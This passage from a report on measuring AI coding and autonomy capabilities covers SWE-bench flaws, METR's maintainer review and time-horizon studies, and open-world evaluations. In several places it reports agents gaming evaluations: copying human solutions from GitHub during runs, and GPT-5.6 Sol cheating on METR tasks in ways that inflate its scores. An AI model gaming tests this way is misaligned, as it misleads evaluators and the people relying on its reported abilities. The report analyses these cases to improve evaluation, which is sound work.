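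Leading models can also become hard to tell apart when their scores are well below 100%. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) note that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all score between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE. On their own 100 tasks, the same models range from 67.3% for Opus 5.5 to under 35% for DeepSeek. The two benchmarks use different grading, but the comparison shows that a tie on one benchmark is weak evidence that models are equally capable. Artificial Analysis no longer includes DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

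### What each remedy repairs

Most proposed remedies deal with leaked answers. They do less about the other problems:

| Remedy | Leaked answers | Training on similar tasks | Saturation | Narrow range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary strings | Helps if developers filter for them | No | No | No |
| Private test set | Helps while it stays private | No | No | No |
| Renewed tasks | Helps until new models train on them | No | Only if new tasks are harder | Not with the same filters |
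| Privately written tasks | Helps while they stay unpublished | Only if they differ in kind | Helps if they are hard enough | Can help |
| Unsolved problems | Helps until someone publishes a solution | Only if they differ in kind | Helps until models solve them | Usually no |

A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canaries and that authors password-protect published tasks. These precautions work best when the benchmark's files are the only source of the answers. For SWE-bench, the answers are also in the source projects' repositories and release notes. GPT-5.2's reasoning about edit_only used information from Django's release notes, which would have stayed in the training data even if developers had filtered out SWE-bench's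 files using a canary.

Private test sets avoid this if the underlying code is private or the solutions have never appeared in public. They can also reveal contamination in public test sets. Deng and colleagues held back 858 tasks that resemble the public part of SWE-bench Pro but come from different repositories. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on these, it has probably benefited from exposure to the public ones.

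Keeping tasks private prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. This matters for SWE-bench Pro, because many of its public tasks turned out to be broken. A private set chosen in the same way as a public one also covers no more kinds of work.

Regularly renewed benchmarks use problems published after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench takes them from programming contests, and SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live take them from GitHub issues. But someone has to keep supplying new tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that the last public set of LiveCodeBench Pro, a related benchmark, covers July to September 2025. Evaluators who want to test 2026 models on problems they weren't trained on must therefore collect newer contest problems themselves. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tries to make renewal sustainable by using an agent to build and check the software environment for each task.

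SWE-rebench (2026) lists 57 fresh problems from 46 repositories for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 65.3%, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified at about the same time was 80.9%. The whole difference can't be attributed to contamination, because the two benchmarks use different projects and scaffolds and the new problems may be harder. With only 57 problems, the choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place. Scores are also hard to compare across months, because in February the maintainers removed an 80-step limit and started telling agents the names of some functions that the tests call.

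Fresh tasks may not be entirely new to a model, either. *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* warns that programmers often copy code between projects, so the solution to a new issue may already exist in another project.

Renewing a benchmark's tasks also doesn't make it broader if the new tasks pass through the old filters. In June 2026, Andriushchenko (2026) described the SWE-rebench collection as 860 Python tasks, taken from pairs of issues and pull requests and filtered for quality, difficulty and reproducibility. SWE-bench-Live also starts with such pairs and runs tests to validate them. A model that has memorised last year's Django fixes gains no advantage on this year's issues. But it still receives a written problem and an existing codebase, and it doesn't have to find out what a medical practice needs or keep a booking service running.

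Writing tasks from scratch gives evaluators more freedom. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, professional engineers wrote change requests for codebases they knew, along with their own unpublished solutions. The 100 tasks cover 11 programming languages, and 76 of them remain private. The median request is 148 words long, while the median solution changes 471 lines, so the agent has to work out much more than in a typical SWE-bench task. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that are difficult for current models, which leaves room for scores to improve.

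Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% doesn't imply that it can do two-thirds of an engineer's work, because the selection favoured tasks that are hard for models and the grading gives partial credit. The agent also still works alone and offline, from one written request in an existing codebase. Evaluators who write their own private tasks could include other kinds of work, but they would have to choose to do so and find a way to grade it.

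Unsolved problems have no answer to leak. They suit mathematics well, where a proof can settle whether an answer is correct. Similarly, some ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks start from software issues that have stayed open for years, although an engineer has to solve each one privately before it can serve as a test. Solving a problem that nobody has solved is strong evidence of ability, but failure is weak evidence of inability when human experts have failed too. Most of what matters for autonomy also requires no new discovery. A model could fail at every open problem and still be able to rent a server or finish a freelance job.

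## What automatic grading misses in finished code

SWE-bench grades a model's patch with tests that the project's developers wrote to check their own fix. Those developers had no reason to make the tests accept other correct fixes or catch every way a fix could go wrong. A test can therefore reject a patch that solves the problem (a false negative) or accept one that doesn't (a false positive). False negatives can lead evaluators to underrate a dangerous model, and false positives can lead them to credit a model with an ability it doesn't have.

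### How tests go wrong

Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's structure. In the task pylint-4551, a user asks for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers' solution adds a function called get_annotation, and their test file imports it by name, but the user's request never mentions that name. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function with that name, the import fails and the tests can't run. Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove tasks like this, but this one passed both their filter and OpenAI's 2024 screening.

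The task sympy-18199 has a different fault. The agent sees only a user's report that nthroot_mod, which solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, misses the answer 0 when a is a multiple of p. The maintainers fixed this in a pull request that also dealt with two other issues, and their tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported issue but failed the tests for the other two.

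Tests can also be too lenient. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the maintainers changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. Brand and Denain cite research in which some models' patches caused faults that appeared only when the researchers ran the whole test suite.

### How many tasks are faulty

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. About 49 had tests that require an unnecessary detail, as in pylint-4551. About 26 had tests for things the task description didn't specify, as in sympy-18199. The other seven or so had various faults.

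Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the full set of 500. A model that solved every fair task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best models now score well above that, so 84% is only an approximate ceiling. Because the audit began with tasks that o3 struggled with, it was better at finding strict tests than lenient ones. It didn't cover the other 362 tasks, where lenient tests may have let bad patches through.

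Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks implied that about 6% of the benchmark was invalid. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

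OpenAI's figure of 16% is higher than the 6% estimate for two reasons, which matter about equally. First, OpenAI looked at 138 suspect tasks, while the 6% estimate is based on 85. At Brand and Denain's rate of 35%, the larger group would contain about 48 faulty tasks, or 10% of the benchmark. Second, OpenAI found faults in a larger share of the tasks it examined, 59.4%. At that rate, the 85 tasks would include about 50 faulty ones, also 10% of the benchmark.

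The larger group is probably an improvement, because Brand and Denain's 85 tasks exclude any faulty task that even one of the five submissions passed by luck or from memory. The higher fault rate is harder to explain, since Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict. OpenAI had more reviewers per task, who may have noticed more faults, which makes its estimate somewhat more convincing. Epoch AI still quotes the 5–10% estimate, although it now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

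SWE-bench Pro turned out to have more faulty tasks. An automated filter examined models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had AI agents run the tests and study the surrounding code to see whether an engineer could reasonably have worked out any missing details. A researcher made the final decision on each task. This review identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

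The engineers' results and the agent review's differed most on lenient tests. The engineers considered these the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, compared with 4.1%, or about 30, in the agent review. Some passes on SWE-bench Pro may therefore be undeserved, so lowering the maximum achievable score isn't enough to correct a result. The true number of faulty tasks may also be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

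### What maintainers make of patches that pass

Even a fair and thorough test checks only what code does, but maintainers also have to read the code, and later developers have to build on it. METR has twice compared test results with human review.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours on each task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't properly do what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed. The sample is very small, and both projects have unusually high standards.

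METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study with real maintainers. METR recruited two from scikit-learn, one from pytest and one from the documentation generator Sphinx. They reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They said whether they would merge it and, if not, gave the main reason. They couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks on such old code, so METR told them the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

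Maintainers can disagree about what makes code good, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its normalised score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all of the human patches pass the tests.

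After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average, while maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after normalising.

### Why maintainers rejected the patches

Maintainers rejected many patches for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke something else in the project or didn't fix the issue. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude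 models.

How much these rejections matter depends on what evaluators want to know. A company that plans to merge an agent's code cares about all of them. Someone assessing danger can mostly disregard style, because an agent that rents a server doesn't need scikit-learn's maintainers to approve its code. Patches that don't fix the issue matter in both cases, because automatic grading counted them as successes. Poor structure could also limit a dangerous agent if it had to keep building on its own code for weeks.

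Maintainers' acceptance of the patches also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the evidence is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. When METR included only models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance improved faster than test scores.

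METR also converted the results into time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its code and 8 minutes when maintainers did. The difference is a rough estimate because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are short and METR had to extrapolate from them.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, which would have raised the human baseline and made the models look worse. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, a METR researcher, expects even a tenfold gap to close quickly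 if AI capabilities double every three to six months.

### Testing METR's assumptions

The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the average gap would still be substantial, at between about 16 and 29 points.

METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for this rate hardly changed the results. But OpenAI found faults in about 16% of the whole benchmark, mostly tests that reject correct solutions, which suggests that METR trusted the tests too much.

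The two findings don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a good patch, while METR counted cases where the tests had rejected one. An agent can also write a bad patch for a task with bad tests. METR checked only a small number of patches and didn't choose them at random. If the true rate were 16%, a random sample of 27 issues would contain one or none about 5% of the time.

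A rough calculation shows how much faulty tests could matter. Suppose 16% of METR's tasks had faulty tests and the models failed all of those tasks. If maintainers would have accepted the failed patches as often as the ones that passed, about 39% of the time, the gap would fall to about 15 points. If they would have accepted them as often as the human patches, it would fall to about 8 points.

| Assumption | Average gap |
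|---|---|
| METR's main result | 24 points |
| No adjustment for the human baseline | 35 points |
| True human baseline of 54% | 16 points |
| True human baseline of 80% | 29 points |
| Faulty tests on 16% of tasks, with 39% of those patches acceptable | 15 points |
| Faulty tests on 16% of tasks, with 68% of those patches acceptable | 8 points |

The last row counts every patch that failed a faulty test as equal to the maintainers' own work, which strongly favors the models. METR therefore seems right to conclude that test scores overstate how often maintainers would accept a patch, but the gap could be well below 24 points.

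### Newer models and real merges

No one appears to have repeated METR's study with models released in 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It is from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers helped Cognition write 150 tasks and set out what a patch would need before they would merge it. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Other patches receive a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as readability.

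In one task, the agent has to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it wherever the program prints a warning. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is the same, so a test that compares output can't detect the difference. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer treats this as a reason not to merge.

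In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best FrontierCode score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Vals AI gives the same model 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent. The comparison suggests that 2026 models still fall short of maintainers' requirements, but it can't replace METR's study, because FrontierCode's tasks are different and probably harder, a language model judges part of the code quality, and it has no baseline for how often maintainers would reject one another's patches.

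Lu and colleagues also say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, though elsewhere they say 81% is the reduction in false positives alone. Outsiders can't easily check the claim because the tasks are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

Maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports measurements of 30 patches that coding agents wrote to speed up software and that maintainers merged. Nine brought no significant improvement or slowed the program on its main workload. Nearly half changed how the software behaved on inputs their tests didn't cover. A maintainer's acceptance is therefore better evidence that code looks right than that it works, especially when the maintainer hasn't measured its effect.

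The tests that agents write may not help much. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak or no explicit checks of the result. Lu and colleagues guard against one kind of weak test by running the agent's new tests on the original code. Tests that pass before the agent has fixed anything can't show that its fix works.

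### Reading the logs

Tests and maintainers both judge the finished patch, which doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators also need to read the agent's logs. A full log contains the agent's instructions, each action and its result, any reasoning the agent wrote down, and the grader's verdict.

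Reading the log of a failed run can help show whether the agent lacked the ability or something else went wrong. In pylint-4551, the log might show a working patch followed by an import error for a name the agent never saw. If the agent edits the wrong file, or gives up after misreading the issue, that suggests it lacked the ability. Other failures come from broken tools, time limits or a model's refusal to attempt the task. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failures. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, though models had already solved 11 of them in someone else's set-up.

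Logs can also reveal passes where the agent didn't solve the task itself. In METR's 2025 comparison, reviewers found that the agent had looked up the human solution on GitHub in several runs. METR excluded those runs, read every other run on the same tasks, and found a few more cases. A grader that saw only the finished patches would have counted these runs as normal passes. Logs are less reliable for detecting memorised answers, because a model may use one without mentioning it in its reasoning.

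Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate the method on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents deal with simulated airline customers. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed unusually often, since these patterns suggest a faulty task. They then gave language models the instructions, the log and the expected answer, but not the grade, and asked whether the agent's work should count as correct. People checked the results. The team found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Some had instructions that contradicted the airline's policy, and others had ambiguous requests or errors in the database or grading.

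Without those 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that agents could complete five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so agents had managed only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the search began with tasks that agents failed, which made it better at finding unfair failures than undeserved passes, so the corrected score could be somewhat too high.

Reading long logs takes a lot of work, and a language model used to read them is another grader that can make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the whole task, and they recommend checking the model's labels against human judgements on logs that nobody used to develop the instructions. This seems reasonable, though how much checking evaluators need depends on what they want to learn. If they are looking for a rare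 and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, they can check each reported case by hand, and the main risk is missing one. To estimate how often agents cheat, they need to know how many cases the model misses and how many it wrongly reports.

The log of a failed run can still be useful for assessing autonomy. An agent might rent a server, install its software and then fail the task because of a typo in the last command. The grader would give it zero, but the log would show that it can rent a server.

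## Task suites measured in human working time

SWE-bench Verified has so few long tasks that its score barely reflects how well a model performs on them. METR collects tasks of very different lengths, times skilled people on them, and works out the task length at which a model fails half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes.

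### How METR measures a time horizon

The original suite combined HCAST (software tasks), RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) and 66 shorter tasks. In one of the longest tasks, the agent writes code that processes payments and catches duplicates across time zones and currencies. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that this task has a 3,000-word specification and took human experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

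METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains where such times come from. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, METR would call it a two-hour task. When it has no reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

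METR then chooses a scaffold for the model on a small set of practice tasks and runs it six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got a pass by cheating. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, the last step is to fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

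Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 1, the model should succeed on 50% of two-hour tasks. For an eight-hour task, *t*/*h* is 4, so the success rate is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. For a 30-minute task it is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%.

METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which in this example is 30 minutes. With a steeper curve (*b* = 2), the same model would have an 80% horizon of one hour, so two models with equal 50% horizons can differ a lot in reliability on shorter tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. With the original curve, it would be about 73 seconds, and METR would need very many tasks that short to measure it accurately.

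The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a model does not necessarily have an even chance on each task at its horizon. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, when the model's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

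### What the suite contains

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks from HCAST and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks, some because their instructions were confusing or because a model could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

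These tasks fill some of the gaps in SWE-bench. Many take much longer than a typical bug fix, and they include machine learning and cybersecurity as well as software engineering. Most are unpublished, which limits contamination.

Another gap is that the tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be graded automatically. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: no task involves other agents, few require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and few penalise a single mistake. An agent running the medical practice's booking service would face all three conditions, and if it deleted the appointments, it might be unable to restore them.

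The horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR measured the same models on a changed suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The shift affected the trend too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had found that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. For models released since 2024, METR's estimate of the doubling time was 109 days with the old suite and 89 days with the new one. Over a year, a doubling time of 109 days multiplies the horizon by 10, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. (METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so the January figures are slightly out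 of date.)

### Where the scale runs out

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to locate the model's horizon, and by early 2026 it was running short of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

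Only five tasks in the suite are that long. If a model solved four of them, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 28% to over 99%. Even an exact success rate would leave the horizon uncertain, because estimating it requires extending the curve beyond the longest tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on exactly 80% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 32 hours if *b* is 2, 64 hours if *b* is 1, and 256 hours if *b* is 0.5.

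Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR got the lowest figure by counting those runs as failures and the highest by counting them as successes. The lowest figure is the most useful for a company deciding whether a model can do a day's work alone, since a customer gains nothing from a faked result. But it is a much weaker bound on what the model could do, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks honestly, and METR can't tell from the runs in which it cheated.

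METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, after the longest tasks had become too easy. It added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

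Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This time horizon, the length of task that models can finish, reportedly doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. These figures are second-hand and come without margins of error, so they are better evidence that the trend has continued than of Astra's exact horizon.

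### The cost of timing people

Longer tasks are expensive to time. If METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on each, it would need 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours of skilled work. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used elsewhere for research engineers, that would cost $480,000. METR counts only successful attempts, so if half the attempts failed after taking just as long, the cost would double to $960,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks or running the models.

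The cost also grows with the horizon. To keep a suite of the same size ahead of models whose horizon doubles every 3.6 months, METR would have to double the hours of human work it pays for just as often. Hiring more people at once would save time but not money, and few people are qualified to do some of these tasks.

Estimating how long a task takes people is much cheaper than timing them, and METR already relies on estimates. In Time Horizon 1.1, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. But METR's check of the SWE-bench Verified labels suggested that developers are not very good at estimating how long a task will take. Errors in these estimates matter most for the leading models, because the longest tasks largely determine their time horizons.

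### What the critics get right

Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased group of people, similar to its own staff. If better-chosen people would have taken half as long on every task, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because if METR's estimates for its longest tasks are too high, recent models look better than they are and progress looks faster than it is.

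METR thinks its task times are probably too long because the people it hires know nothing about the project beforehand. They work more like new employees or freelancers than like someone who has maintained the code for years. A two-hour task might take that maintainer much less time.

Marcus argues that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. GPT-5's results partly support him, because it always solves some two-hour tasks and always fails others, which would not happen if human time were all that mattered. But success rates fall as tasks get longer, so human time still helps predict which tasks a model can do. That prediction holds on average for a particular mix of tasks, and it can mislead when applied to a different mix.

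Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with records of real work at OpenAI and Google, and concludes that extrapolations from METR's data greatly overestimate what agents can do there. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives some of OpenAI's figures for assignments that agents completed without human intervention:

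| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the October figures, with each group at the midpoint of its range, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. A working week is nearly 20 times as long. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's staff may have been using several models, and work that takes an employee who knows the project an hour may take METR's freelancers much longer. Even so, a gap this large is good evidence that messy research work is harder for agents than METR's tasks.

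The same calculation for March gives a horizon of about 50 minutes. That implies a doubling time of roughly five months, slower than METR's 3.6 but still fast. Naam bases his argument about growth on the 80% horizon, which he says increased much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. The OpenAI figures are consistent with this, since the curve's 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. That estimate is very rough because both lengths are far below those of the shortest assignments in the table.

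Naam's evidence counts against using METR's horizon to predict when AI will take over research. METR has warned against such readings and says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Witkin goes further, claiming that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance, but that seems too strong. A model that can finish a self-contained software task lasting several days has certainly passed the coding half of OpenAI's old Medium level, which asked only for well-specified tasks in a small repository. The horizon can show that a model has such abilities, but it can rarely show that a model lacks an ability, because the scale has repeatedly reached its upper limit just as models became more capable.

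### Suites that add other kinds of work

Task length explains only part of the variation in OpenAI's figures. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing software for running models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Evaluators therefore need to vary the kind of work as well as its length.

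*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares agents with experts on machine-learning research problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published AI papers. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) covers work on the command line, including setting up servers. In *MirrorCode* (Epoch AI and METR, 2026), agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code.

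| Suite | Size | What decides the score | Result at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 problems | Improvement measured against a reference solution | Best agents beat experts when both had 2 hours; experts narrowly led with 8 |
| MLE-bench | 75 contests | Whether the result would have won a Kaggle medal | o1-preview reached medal level in 16.9% |
| PaperBench | 20 papers | A language model checks 8,316 separate requirements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% |
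| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 tasks | Tests of the machine's final state | Leading agents scored under 65% |
| MirrorCode | More than 20 programs | Whether the output matches the original program's | Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines |

The first three results are for models from 2024, so they show how hard the tasks were then, but not how well current models perform.

The three research suites require the agent to run experiments and decide what to try next, which SWE-bench almost never does. Tasks in RE-Bench and MLE-bench have no single correct solution. An agent can keep improving its result, and evaluators can measure how much it gains from more time. MLE-bench also doesn't require evaluators to time people, because Kaggle already has scores from thousands of contestants. The drawback is that the contests are public, and some winners have explained their methods online.

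PaperBench is closer to a whole research project. The agent has to replicate a paper without the original code, writing and running everything itself. The rubrics give partial credit, which helps to show how far a failed attempt got, but the score depends on the judgement of the language model that marks it. Because the paper already supplies the question and a rough method, a high score would be evidence that a model can carry out research someone else has planned.

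Terminal-Bench tests more practical tasks, such as setting up a working server. That is part of what the booking service needs, and part of what OpenAI had in mind when it listed renting a server as an example of Medium autonomy. But the agent works in a prepared environment, so it never has to pay for the server or keep it running for a month.

MirrorCode resembles ProgramBench, but it gives agents example tests to work towards as well as the program itself. Opus 4.6's success in rebuilding a MirrorCode program is therefore compatible with the ProgramBench results, where no model had fully rebuilt a program by May 2026. The researchers guess that a human engineer would take 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild the same program, a toolkit for biologists called gotree, but nobody has timed a person on it. The wide range shows how imprecise human working time becomes as a unit when tasks are too long to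 measure.

METR has also tried using money instead of time as the unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 since May 2024.

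METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by Claude Opus 4.6 to work out that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% increase in speed. It then had six models start from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

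This approach has clear advantages for research engineering because the score has no obvious maximum and includes computing costs, which can exceed salaries in this field. But the human figure is based on very few people, and METR calls it very uncertain. It also covers only one problem, which many skilled people had already spent almost two years improving. An agent might do much better on a project where nobody has yet found the easy gains.

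All of these suites give the agent a goal and a way to measure success. In its November 2026 update, METR included tasks where success is hard to judge. It asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Reports differ on how close the best models came to METR's bar on work that depends heavily on judgement. Faisal reports that none reached it, while Newsroom America says that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Expert readers grade the work, so this kind of test is slow to run and its results are hard to put on the same scale as a time horizon. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such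 tasks to remain difficult to establish.

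## Evaluations built on single long projects

A suite of tasks that each take weeks would be very expensive to run and hard to grade. Some researchers have instead given an agent one long project and closely studied what it did. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls these open-world evaluations and surveys ten of them, including projects in which agents wrote a web browser, ran a small shop and played Pokémon.

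### Five dimensions

There is no sharp line between an open-world evaluation and a difficult benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues look at five dimensions and go by the overall pattern:

| Dimension | SWE-bench Verified | Typical open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | An isolated copy of a repository | Live services, platforms or customers |
| Length | Mostly under an hour of human work | Days or weeks of human work |
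| Number of tasks | 500 | One or a few |
| Human intervention | None during a run | People help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test |
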